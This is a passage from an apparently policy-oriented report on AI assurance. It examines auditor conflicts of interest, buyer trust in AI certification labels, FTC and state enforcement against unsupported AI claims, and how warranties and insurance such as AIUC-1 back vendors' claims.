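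The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also reinforce one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could simply keep the extra money, and without random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor even if there were re-checks. There is some evidence that accuracy pay works by itself, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when that pay began in the second year, but something else may have changed at the same time.

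Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. Their reform may be harder to copy for AI, because a second laboratory can check a chimney reading by measuring again a few days later, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a company governs its AI well. Local Law 144 audits are closer to the Gujarat case, because another auditor could recalculate the selection rates from the same records.

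### Credit ratings and vehicle tests

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's was already charging them, and Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it did the same. Its ratings then rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, which makes an unrelated change in method a less likely explanation.

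Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison, with a similar result, of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Competition between assessors can make the problem worse. Bennett and colleagues, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), studied private garages' emissions tests on cars. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. The study is observational, so garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways. Drivers want a pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. Because rules limited price competition, leniency was one of the few things garages could offer to attract customers. A fixed fee is therefore not much help if customers can still choose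 another assessor.

### Other ways to choose and pay

| Remedy | Intended effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The client cannot pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one | Assessors must keep learning unfamiliar systems, and all of them must be competent |
| Pooled fees | An assessor's income does not depend on pleasing one client | Somebody must collect a levy and set a fee that covers the work |
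| Buyer pays | The assessor works for the person relying on the result | Other buyers can use the result for free, so each may wait for another to pay |
| Insurer pays | The payer loses money if the assessor misses a risk | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| Rotation | The assessor and client have less time to become close | Each new assessor starts from scratch, and the client may still choose the next one |
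| Back-checks | A false report is more likely to come to light | Somebody must pay for a second examination of a sample |
| Inspector of auditors | A public or professional body can punish poor work | It needs expert staff and legal powers, and may itself be lax |

Making the buyer pay for an assessment works better when the buyer bears the risk, as with a leak of its own data. Under Local Law 144, the employer buys the software and hires the auditor, but the applicants are the people at risk. A bad result exposes the employer to lawsuits, so the employer has much the same reason as the vendor to hope for a good one. Insurers don't bear the applicants' risk either if rejected applicants never find out why they were rejected and never sue.

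Rotating assessors looks like a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row at a plant, and false reports were still common. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit complex AI systems better than a new assessor every time.

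Back-checks are probably the best value where someone can repeat the measurement. If a scheme re-checks 20% of reports at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. At 5%, the chance is still 40%. If a re-check costs as much as the original examination, these rates add 20% and 5% to the cost of the scheme. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions, and that over a longer period auditors might collude with the people who check them.

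The theoretical objection to flat fees is that a certifier that must charge everyone the same may reveal less about quality, as in Pollrich and Strausz's model. The auditors in Gujarat had less room to do this because the rules fixed the format of their reports. But about 30% of the plants in the reformed group submitted no audit in each year, and some of these chose to risk a penalty instead. A reformed Local Law 144 could make bad results harder to hide by having auditors send them directly to the city.

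For the most advanced AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They model it on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the 2002 reform. They also want assessors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. They list insurers, regulators and an industry levy as possible ways to pay assessors instead of having the client pay, but do not recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well they work. New York City missed most of the potential violations that the comptroller found, which suggests that an inspector also needs enough staff and expertise.

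### The case for reputation

Defenders of client-paid assessors reply that an assessor's reputation is its main asset. They argue that nobody would pay for an audit by a firm known to approve everything, and that a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to keep one. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. The researchers also expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large firms.

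The risk of scandal deters an auditor from false reports only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a false report keeps a client worth $10,000 to the auditor, while a scandal would cost it $500,000. Leniency is profitable as long as the chance of a scandal is below 2%. Outsiders notice a bad audit only if they have something to compare it with, and for most AI badges they don't. A few well-known firms have long dominated financial auditing and credit rating, but Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that their prominence does not keep reports reliable without a regulator.

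An assessor can also have two reputations, one for strictness, which readers value, and one for speed and leniency, which clients may prefer if they only need a document to satisfy the law. A job applicant in New York may care which firm audited an employer's software but has no say in choosing the firm.

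## How buyers read labels and certificates

A strict auditor's mark does buyers little good if they cannot tell it from a lenient auditor's. Experiments have found that labels make people more willing to use AI, but few have tested whether labels help people choose better AI.

### How much a label raises trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed a sample of 302 people in Switzerland that matched the census by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness. They rated how much they would trust the system and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, and asked for the same ratings for a system with the label.

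| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Scharowski and colleagues call these effects small to medium, ranging from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations. They used the standard deviation of the changes in individual people's ratings. Measured against the standard deviation of the first ratings instead, the nine-point rise in high-stakes trust is only about 0.3 standard deviations.

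Even that may be too high, because participants rated the same systems twice in a 15-minute survey, with an introduction to the label in between, and could easily guess which answer the researchers expected. The survey had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 francs towards the cost of the sample, though the researchers say it had no part in the work.

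de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first problem by showing a label to some participants and not to others. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applicants. Those who saw an invented "trustworthy AI" label scored 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to use the system.

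The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven principles from an EU expert group. Compared with no label, the simple label raised intention to use by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5. The detailed label also produced significantly more trust than the simple one, although a list of principles is not evidence that a system follows them. A vendor could therefore gain trust by adding words to its badge without any further testing.

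Both samples came from social media and were mostly people in their twenties and thirties living in Germany. For the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues recruited a sample of 846 people meant to resemble the British population. The detailed label raised intention to use by only about 0.6 points, roughly a quarter of its effect in the second experiment. The scenarios and instructions had also changed, so the broader sample may not explain the whole difference. Unlike the Swiss survey, this experiment found no sign that labels mattered more when the stakes were high.

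### Worries that a label does not address

Before the Swiss survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, ten of them women and five students. The interviewees worried mostly about their data, including how a company stores it and who else receives it, and they thought the label dealt with this well. They were less satisfied with how it handled accuracy. One wanted a criterion to distinguish a system that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". In the larger survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

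Interviewees also misunderstood some of what the label covered. Its definition of "security" matched what 11 of the 12 had in mind, but only two had the same understanding of "fair user interaction" as the label. The "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running, but a reader could easily take "reliability" to mean that the service gives correct answers.

The label was persuasive despite these gaps. Among the 66 survey participants who chose the hiring scenario, willingness to use the system rose from 36 to 64 points, even though they had learned nothing about how often it picked the right applicants.

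Fairness is harder still to communicate to people who do not expect AI to be unfair. Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study for the UK government, describes focus groups with 35 people who each attended two sessions. Most struggled to see how technology could produce unfair results in, for example, job applications. They understood safety testing at once because they knew it from cars, but "bias audit" sounded like jargon to them. New York's hiring law relies on applicants to use published bias audits, but many applicants may not know what a bias audit is.

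The focus groups also showed that a certificate may not overcome fear. Many of the less digitally confident participants would not trust a self-driving car even if it had a certificate, and many participants wanted to see other people use one first. Participants didn't need a certificate for unlocking a phone with their face, because they assumed that a well-known brand had tested the feature.

### Who should issue the label

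In both countries, people wanted somebody other than the seller to issue the label. Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about who should award it, and 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. The British participants wanted an issuer that was independent and understood AI, and they cared more about who the issuer was than about what it did. They did not trust developers to assess their own products, since developers profit from a favourable result. Some also doubted that the government was competent to do it.

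Private firms issue most badges on AI products today, so buyers who acted on these preferences would ignore many of them. But buyers need some knowledge of how certification works to act on their preferences. According to Thinks Insight and Strategy, participants found "certified" clear but struggled to explain how "accreditation" differed from it. They could not tell whether a "trusted third party" was an independent body or a business. When they heard of a product from "a certified AI company", they assumed the developer would do the checks, and they liked this less than certification of the product or of a professional. They could therefore mistake a company's accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a self-declaration.

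In everyday life, the participants rarely investigated anything. They relied on brands, friends' experience, a professional-looking website and symbols such as the browser padlock. One said she would not use a site without the padlock. Her rule is sensible, but the padlock only means the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too.

Thirty-five people are too few to estimate how common these views are in Britain. Thinks Insight and Strategy also cautions that participants asked for more detail about assurance only after long discussion, and that they already used products such as Alexa without it.

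### More trust or better choices

A label improves decisions only if it steers people towards good products more than towards bad ones. Suppose that any label raises the chance that a customer buys a product from 50% to 60%, and that 600 safe and 400 unsafe products each have one potential customer. A strict label on 540 safe and 40 unsafe products would add 54 sales of safe products and four of unsafe ones. A lax label on the same number of safe products but 320 unsafe ones would add 32 sales of unsafe products and still only 54 of safe ones. If the label mainly attracted sellers of unsafe products, and appeared on 180 safe and 240 unsafe products, it would add 18 sales of safe products and 24 of unsafe ones. A survey about trust would find the same ten-point gain in all three cases.

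The Swiss survey and the three label experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because the AI systems in them were imaginary and none was better than another. Erlei and colleagues' "lemons" experiment, by contrast, measured choices between better and worse systems.

### Familiar, invented and doubtful seals

Research on web seals comes somewhat closer to real decisions. In an online laboratory experiment with 300 subjects, two seals from the European market had no significant effect on purchases on average, but the much more widespread of the two did raise the probability of a purchase. Two seals are too few to establish that familiarity caused the difference. If it did, a strict new seal would bring a shop little extra business until many other shops had adopted it.

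Buyers may also think they recognise a mark they have never seen. *Online shoppers trust all trustmarks* (Leenders, 2019) describes a German student's thesis, for which she surveyed 1,007 Germans online about trustmarks, including one she had invented. More respondents claimed to know the invented mark than one of the real ones. About 67% said that a seal plays a major role when they buy from an unfamiliar shop, and respondents trusted seals even when they knew little or nothing about what the seals meant. They also found a website more trustworthy the more marks it carried. The evidence is weak because it comes from a trade magazine's three-paragraph summary of a student project, and the invented mark may have resembled a real one. If the finding about multiple marks holds for AI products, a vendor could benefit from adding a self-assessment badge to a row of stronger ones.

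People distinguish between seals when someone explains the difference. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) showed 757 Americans the website of an invented cloud-storage service with an invented seal, "Trusted Cloud". Four of the five groups then read a magazine article about the seal. The article varied in whether it described the seal as reliable and whether it described the issuer as credible.

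Participants who read good news about both the seal and its issuer had fewer doubts than any of the other three groups. Bad news about either one was enough to raise doubts about both. Which article participants read explained about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7% of the variation in mistrust of the issuer, which are moderate effects for a few paragraphs of text.

Participants who mistrusted the seal's issuer were more likely to mistrust the cloud company and suspect it of trying to manipulate them. Lins and colleagues conclude that a doubtful seal can backfire on the company that displays it. That is plausible, but every group saw the seal, so the experiment does not show that a company would have done better without one. The link between the two kinds of mistrust is also only a correlation between answers in the same questionnaire.

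The experiment gave participants more help than shoppers usually get. The researchers showed the seal again to anyone who overlooked it on the website, and the panel company removed people who rushed or failed attention checks. Real shoppers rush, and few read an article about a seal before they buy. Lins and colleagues recommend that seals link to information about the issuer and the examination. This would help readers who click, but others may still assume too much. The same paper cites a study in which more than half of consumers wrongly believed that a seal's issuer approved of the company's business practices.

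### Readers who overlook silence

Buyers must also interpret the absence of a label or test result. The unravelling argument assumes that they take it as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the lack of one.

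Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how their earlier choices had turned out. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

The five vendors from the earlier example, with products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, show how this stops unravelling. Suppose buyers are only mildly suspicious and will pay 50 for a product whose vendor discloses nothing. The vendors at 60, 80 and 100 still disclose, but the other two earn more by staying silent. Their products are worth 30 on average, so buyers overpay by an average of 20. If buyers were properly suspicious, the vendor at 40 would disclose to distinguish itself from the vendor at 20.

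Feedback could correct such mistakes where buyers soon discover what they have bought. It is less likely to help with AI safety, which buyers often cannot judge even after using a product. AI vendors with poor safety test results can therefore expect to get away with not publishing them for longer than vendors of slow laptops could with poor speed results.

The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues suggests one way to make a missing label more noticeable. Participants rated two AI systems. Some saw a label on one of them, while others saw no label on either. Each unlabelled system came with a sentence stating that it had not received a label. People who had seen a labelled system scored the unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower, on a seven-point scale, for both competence and intention to use.

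Ordinary websites carry no such sentence, so the effect there could be weaker. The drop also occurred even though participants had no other reason to think the system was bad. A notice would be fairer if it distinguished "never applied" from "failed". A VoxEU column argues from research on disclosure that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### How public agencies use vendors' answers

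Professional buyers can ask a vendor about anything it leaves out. US agencies that buy AI often do this with the AI FactSheet, a form created by the GovAI Coalition, which is a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a system's data, performance and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and reviewed 39 completed forms.

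Agencies often hoped to use the form to assess risks or check compliance, while vendors often treated it as marketing or as an obligation that carried little risk. The answers frequently lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that an agency would need for its decision. Vendors had little to gain from precise answers, which could help competitors or create legal trouble. The coalition publishes completed forms in a registry, which lets agencies compare products but probably makes vendors more cautious.

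The registry can also look more like an endorsement than it is. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. Vendors must submit a form to join the coalition, so some may fill it in mainly for that reason. Small cities are poorly placed to check the answers themselves. One interviewee was a finance specialist in a city of just over 20,000 people, and earlier research found that many agencies struggle to interpret vendors' answers.

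Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation, followed by demonstrations, tests or an outside evaluation. If a vendor describes its chatbot as "highly accurate", an agency might ask for the error rate, the test questions and the version tested. If the vendor declines, the agency can record the refusal, which a row of badges would not show, and ask competing vendors for the same information. This follow-up takes staff time, which many agencies hoped the form would save.

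The interviews cover organisations already interested in AI governance, and other agencies may ask less. Two researchers with AI expertise judged the forms, so their review measures what the forms contained rather than what an ordinary purchasing officer would notice. There is less evidence on private companies. Trade articles report that corporate buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 reports, but not how often a buyer reads beyond the auditor's opinion or rejects a vendor because of an exception.

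An agency could test whether badges, completed forms and audit reports help its staff choose better products. It could give purchasing staff files on ten chatbots, five of which had failed an accuracy or security test, and ask which they would buy. Some staff would get only the badges, others the completed forms and others the full audit reports. The agency could then check whether staff with the full reports chose fewer faulty chatbots than the others or only felt more confident.

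## Penalties, warranties and insurance behind a claim

A buyer who cannot judge the evidence behind a badge can still ask what the vendor would lose if the claim were false. A vendor that would owe a large fine, or compensation to every customer, has a reason to check its claims before making them. So far, the sums at stake in most AI claims are small, and vendors can often avoid the risk altogether by making vaguer claims.

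### Unsupported claims in US law

Under US law, the FTC treats an advertising claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it. In guidance on facial recognition, the FTC (2024) warned that a company needs proof at the time it claims its tool is accurate and free of bias, and that testing afterwards is not enough. The agency can therefore win a case without proving that a product fails, by showing that the seller never had adequate evidence, which is useful when defects are hard to see.

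Three FTC cases and one from Texas show how this works for AI. All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company and product | Claim | Problem alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| accessiBe, a website plug-in | Makes any website meet the WCAG accessibility guidelines | Many customers' sites still did not meet them | $1 million, and no such claims without evidence |
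| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | Over 98% accurate on all types of text | No reliable tests across the types of text it named | No payment; must hold evidence for future claims and email customers about the case |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition software | "Zero gender or racial bias" | No adequate evidence of equal performance | No payment; must have competent testing before making similar claims |
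| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | Figures "likely inaccurate", according to Texas | No fine; must explain its figures for five years |

accessiBe had promised a good deal. According to the law firm Hunton, it advertised that one line of code would meet 30% of the guidelines' requirements at once and that its AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed on basic parts of a page such as menus, headings and images. The FTC also accused accessiBe of making third-party articles and reviews look independent without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. Customers who tried to check the company's claim may therefore have read more of its own marketing.

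The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the model behind Workado's AI detector could reliably classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. It would therefore miss about 47 of every 100 such texts, compared with two at the advertised accuracy.

IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC put the number at about 100,000 people, whose pictures the company had altered to create more images. The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. Ferguson (2024) noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the software did not rank among the top hundred algorithms in US government tests.

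Pieces sold its software to at least four large Texas hospitals. An error rate as low as the one it advertised is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one summary in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. The result depends on what counts as "severe". Under the settlement described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must define any such figure in its advertising and explain the calculation, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that its figure was accurate.

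### How much a false claim costs

Three of the four companies paid nothing, partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Once an order is final, each violation of it can bring a fine of up to $51,744. A vendor that has never been caught therefore mostly risks legal fees and lost customers. Enforcement can also be slow, as it was with TRUSTe and ControlScan.

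Enforcement also depends on politics. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, because it decided that the complaint had been legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes this as the first result of a White House plan directing the agency to review all its existing orders for such burdens. But the agency objected to punishing a tool because customers might misuse it, and it has continued to bring cases against sellers for false claims about their own products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which paid $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

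The FTC may act against the largest developers next. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, though such a demand is not an accusation. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency also wants their marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

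### A certificate from an invented certifier

Lying to the government is more expensive, as a data centre case shows. AiNET, a Maryland company, ran a data centre under contract for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The contract earned AiNET about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018, according to Bisnow, and required the centre to meet a published standard for reliability and security.

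Prosecutors accused AiNET's chief executive, Deepak Jain, of inventing a certifier called Uptime Council and drafting letters from it awarding his data centre the highest possible rating. According to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), an employee sent the SEC an updated Uptime Council letter five years later, on Jain's instructions. The Justice Department said the SEC had trouble with the centre's security, cooling and power, all of which the rating standard covers.

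In January 2026 Jain entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges while the defendant keeps to certain terms. He had to pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service. In August he and AiNET agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a separate civil case, as Peoples Gazette's *AiNET, CEO settle with U.S. SEC over submitting claims* (2026) reports. The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a dishonest contractor.

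These payments add up to at most $3.3 million, if none overlap, which is less than a third of what the contract brought in. But AiNET also had to run a data centre for that money, so its profit may have been much smaller. The buyer could have avoided the affair by asking who had accredited Uptime Council, or who else it had certified.

### Marks without authorisation in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans companies from displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. It also bans them from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Both practices are always illegal, so an authority does not have to show that anybody was misled. When national authorities act together against an infringement that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

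A vendor would break this rule by copying Nemko's AI Trust Mark onto its website without permission, but probably not by drawing its own shield labelled "Trusted AI", because that needs nobody else's authorisation. The ban protects honest certifiers from forgery but does not stop anyone from setting up a lax mark and authorising itself to use it. The EU has closed that gap only for sustainability labels. The directive also covers only sales to consumers, so a bank buying a chatbot has to rely on the weaker general rules on misleading advertising to businesses.

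### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies specifically to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

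"Catastrophic" here covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The rule does not cover a false statement about a chatbot's accuracy or its treatment of job applicants. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI either. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, adds that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying and dropped provisions on liability.

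No penalty under SB 53's rule on false statements appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The closest case is California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the allegations include deceptive safety claims. California had laws against deception and public nuisance long before SB 53, so a win for the state would not necessarily show that the new rule works. But the case could establish how specific a safety claim must be before a court will punish the developer for it.

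### Why vague words are safer

Vagueness does not always protect a seller. IntelliVision claimed its software had "zero gender or racial bias", which could mean several things. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, declined to pick one meaning and argued that because IntelliVision had left the choice to consumers, it had to be able to support every reasonable reading. One such reading was that the software had equal error rates for men and women and for different races, which it did not.

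This argument works only if a reasonable reader would take the words as a statement of fact. Lawyers call praise that nobody could measure "puffery", and sellers don't have to prove it. "We build AI responsibly" gives no error rate to test. "We take catastrophic risk seriously" is almost impossible to prove false under SB 53, and a home-made shield with the word "Trustworthy" needs no authorisation in Europe. AiNET got into trouble because its contract named a standard that an inspector could check the building against.

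The law therefore makes precise claims riskier than vague ones. The FTC could test Workado's 98% figure, but a competitor that called its detector "powerful and dependable" would have been much safer. A cautious lawyer may well advise a vendor to delete the number, even if it is true and would help buyers. Customers with enough bargaining power can get around this by writing the number into the contract.

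### What a warranty tells the buyer

A warranty is a promise to compensate the buyer if the product fails. Grossman (1981) explains why it can also reveal the product's quality. Suppose a warranty pays $1,000 for a failure. A vendor whose product fails 2% of the time expects to pay $20 per customer, while one with a 20% failure rate expects to pay $200. If buyers will pay $100 more for a product with the warranty, the first vendor gains $80 per customer by offering it and the second loses $100. Only the reliable vendor offers the warranty, so buyers can tell the two apart without testing the products.

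Grossman argues that a full warranty makes buyers indifferent to quality, because the seller bears all the loss. Buyers would then suspect the worst of any seller that refused to offer one. Buyers enforce the warranty themselves and keep any payout, so they have a stronger reason than a busy regulator to pursue a failure.

The argument holds only if customers can prove failures. If customers in the example could prove only one failure in ten, the warranty would cost the reliable vendor $2 and the unreliable one $20. Both would offer it, so it would no longer help buyers tell them apart. The argument also requires that customers can't cause the failures themselves. A chatbot's mistakes depend partly on the questions people ask and the documents they supply, so a vendor that promised to pay for every mistake would also pay for those caused by careless customers.

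AI performance warranties deal with this by measuring an agreed task. A vendor of fraud detection software, for example, might guarantee that it will catch at least 95% of fraudulent payments in a quarter. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured such guarantees since 2018 and reimburses vendors for their payouts. A warranty of this kind typically excludes failures caused by changes in the customer's data, uses the vendor did not approve, or alterations to the system. It also caps the payout, often in relation to the fee. If the cap were one year's fees, a customer that paid $60,000 a year and lost $2 million through an undetected fraud could recover only 3% of its loss.

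Standard terms for general-purpose AI offer much less protection. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users outside Europe provided the service "as is", with no warranty that its answers would be accurate, and limited the company's liability to the previous year's fees or $100, whichever was greater. Business contracts are usually more generous but also cap liability. Such terms are common throughout the software industry, so they are not a sign of an unusually bad product. A company can therefore display a security badge on the same website where it disclaims the accuracy of its product's answers, and only the disclaimer is a binding statement about accuracy.

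Vendors are more willing to promise money for risks they think they can manage. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, under certain conditions. Buyers can learn from comparing the risks a vendor will pay for with those it mentions only in its marketing.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer's incentive

An insurer has to pay when an insured product fails, so it has a reason to find out beforehand how likely failure is. For this reason, American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, now a well-known certifier of electrical goods, in its early years. AIUC-1 applies the same idea to AI agents.

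The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Its criteria cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A vendor needs both an audit of its controls and technical tests of the agent. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or obey malicious instructions, and repeat the tests every quarter. Outside firms approved by AIUC do the audits. The first was Schellman, which also examines companies for SOC 2 reports. Vendors of certified agents can then buy insurance against losses that the agent causes.

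These features address several criticisms of other badges. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be a year old and involve no test of a model, while AIUC-1 requires product tests several times a year. But no separate accreditation body oversees AIUC, which writes the criteria, approves the auditors and has an interest in selling the insurance.

A company that sells insurance for AI agents has more reason to be strict about which agents it covers if it pays the claims itself. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and pays $1 million if an agent causes a serious loss. If a safe agent has a 3% chance of causing one each year and an unsafe agent has a 15% chance, the expected payments are $30,000 and $150,000. An insurer that bears the whole loss makes an average of $70,000 on the safe agent and loses an average of $50,000 on the unsafe one, so it has reason to tell them apart. An intermediary that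 designs the policy, passes the risk to other insurers and keeps a 20% commission earns $20,000 from either agent. It would eventually suffer if those insurers lost money and withdrew, but a young company that needs customers may care more about this year's sales.

Even an insurer that bears the loss need not be strict. It could charge the unsafe vendor a premium of $200,000, and both vendors would then carry the same badge, with only the premium showing the difference. It could also lower the policy's limit or exclude the most likely losses. A buyer who wants to know how confident the insurer is should therefore ask for the limit, the exclusions and, if the vendor will reveal it, the premium.

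### Exclusions and audits by underwriters

Bauer (2026) reports in *Insuring the Fallback* that general liability policies, which cover a business against many kinds of claim, began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, insurers started to offer AI-specific policies, with maximum payments per organisation in the tens of millions. A vendor that says it is "fully insured" may therefore have no cover for generative AI if it holds only a general liability policy.

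Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to public agencies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from that requirement. The proposal is still reasonable, because an agency cannot tell what a policy is worth while it is unclear whether the policy covers AI.

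Bauer uses an economic model to ask whether more insurance would make certificates more informative. The model covers professional firms that use AI, such as radiology practices, not the companies that sell it. Only some firms have kept staff who can catch the AI's mistakes, and clients cannot see which ones. A firm can signal its skill by pledging to pay damages when a mistake gets through. Skilled firms expect to pay less often, so the pledge works like the warranty in Grossman's argument.

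The pledge is worth only as much as the money available to pay it, which comes partly from the firm and partly from an insurer. The insurer may audit the firm, for instance by inspecting training logs and staff rosters. If the insurer can tell from the audit how skilled the firm is, it sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it charges skilled and unskilled firms the same, so the insured part of the pledge no longer costs unskilled firms more.

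Bauer calculates the range of jobs, measured by how much the client has at stake, for which one certificate can separate the two kinds of firm. At its widest, this range is proportional to

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the probability that the audit reveals the firm's skill. Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer $9 million and the mark-up is 20%. If the insurer never audits, the total is $1 million, and it stays there even if the insurer doubles its capital. If audits succeed half the time, the total is $6.4 million.

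Even if an insurer does not audit, its capital makes the certificate work for some bigger jobs in the model, but the certificate stops working for some smaller ones. Skilled firms may also have to subsidise the unskilled firms that pay the same premium. In Bauer's main example, skilled firms keep 49% of the gains from certification if the insurer does not audit and 97% if its audits are perfect.

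However, more auditing can reduce the range of jobs for which certificates are available. Clients may learn the audit's result from brokers or tender documents, and then they no longer need the pledge. If 35% of the insurer's information reaches clients, certificates are available for the widest range of jobs when audits succeed 82% of the time. If 95% reaches them, the range is widest when audits succeed only 15.5% of the time. Clients are no worse off, because they have already learned what they wanted to know.

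The numbers come from an invented scenario, and Bauer, who works for a compliance firm, has not tested the model on real policies. If the model's main result carries over to AI vendors, a policy with a $50 million limit would be weak evidence about a product if the insurer asked only for a questionnaire, and a $5 million policy from an insurer that had tested the product would be stronger evidence.

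### Losses that nobody will pay for

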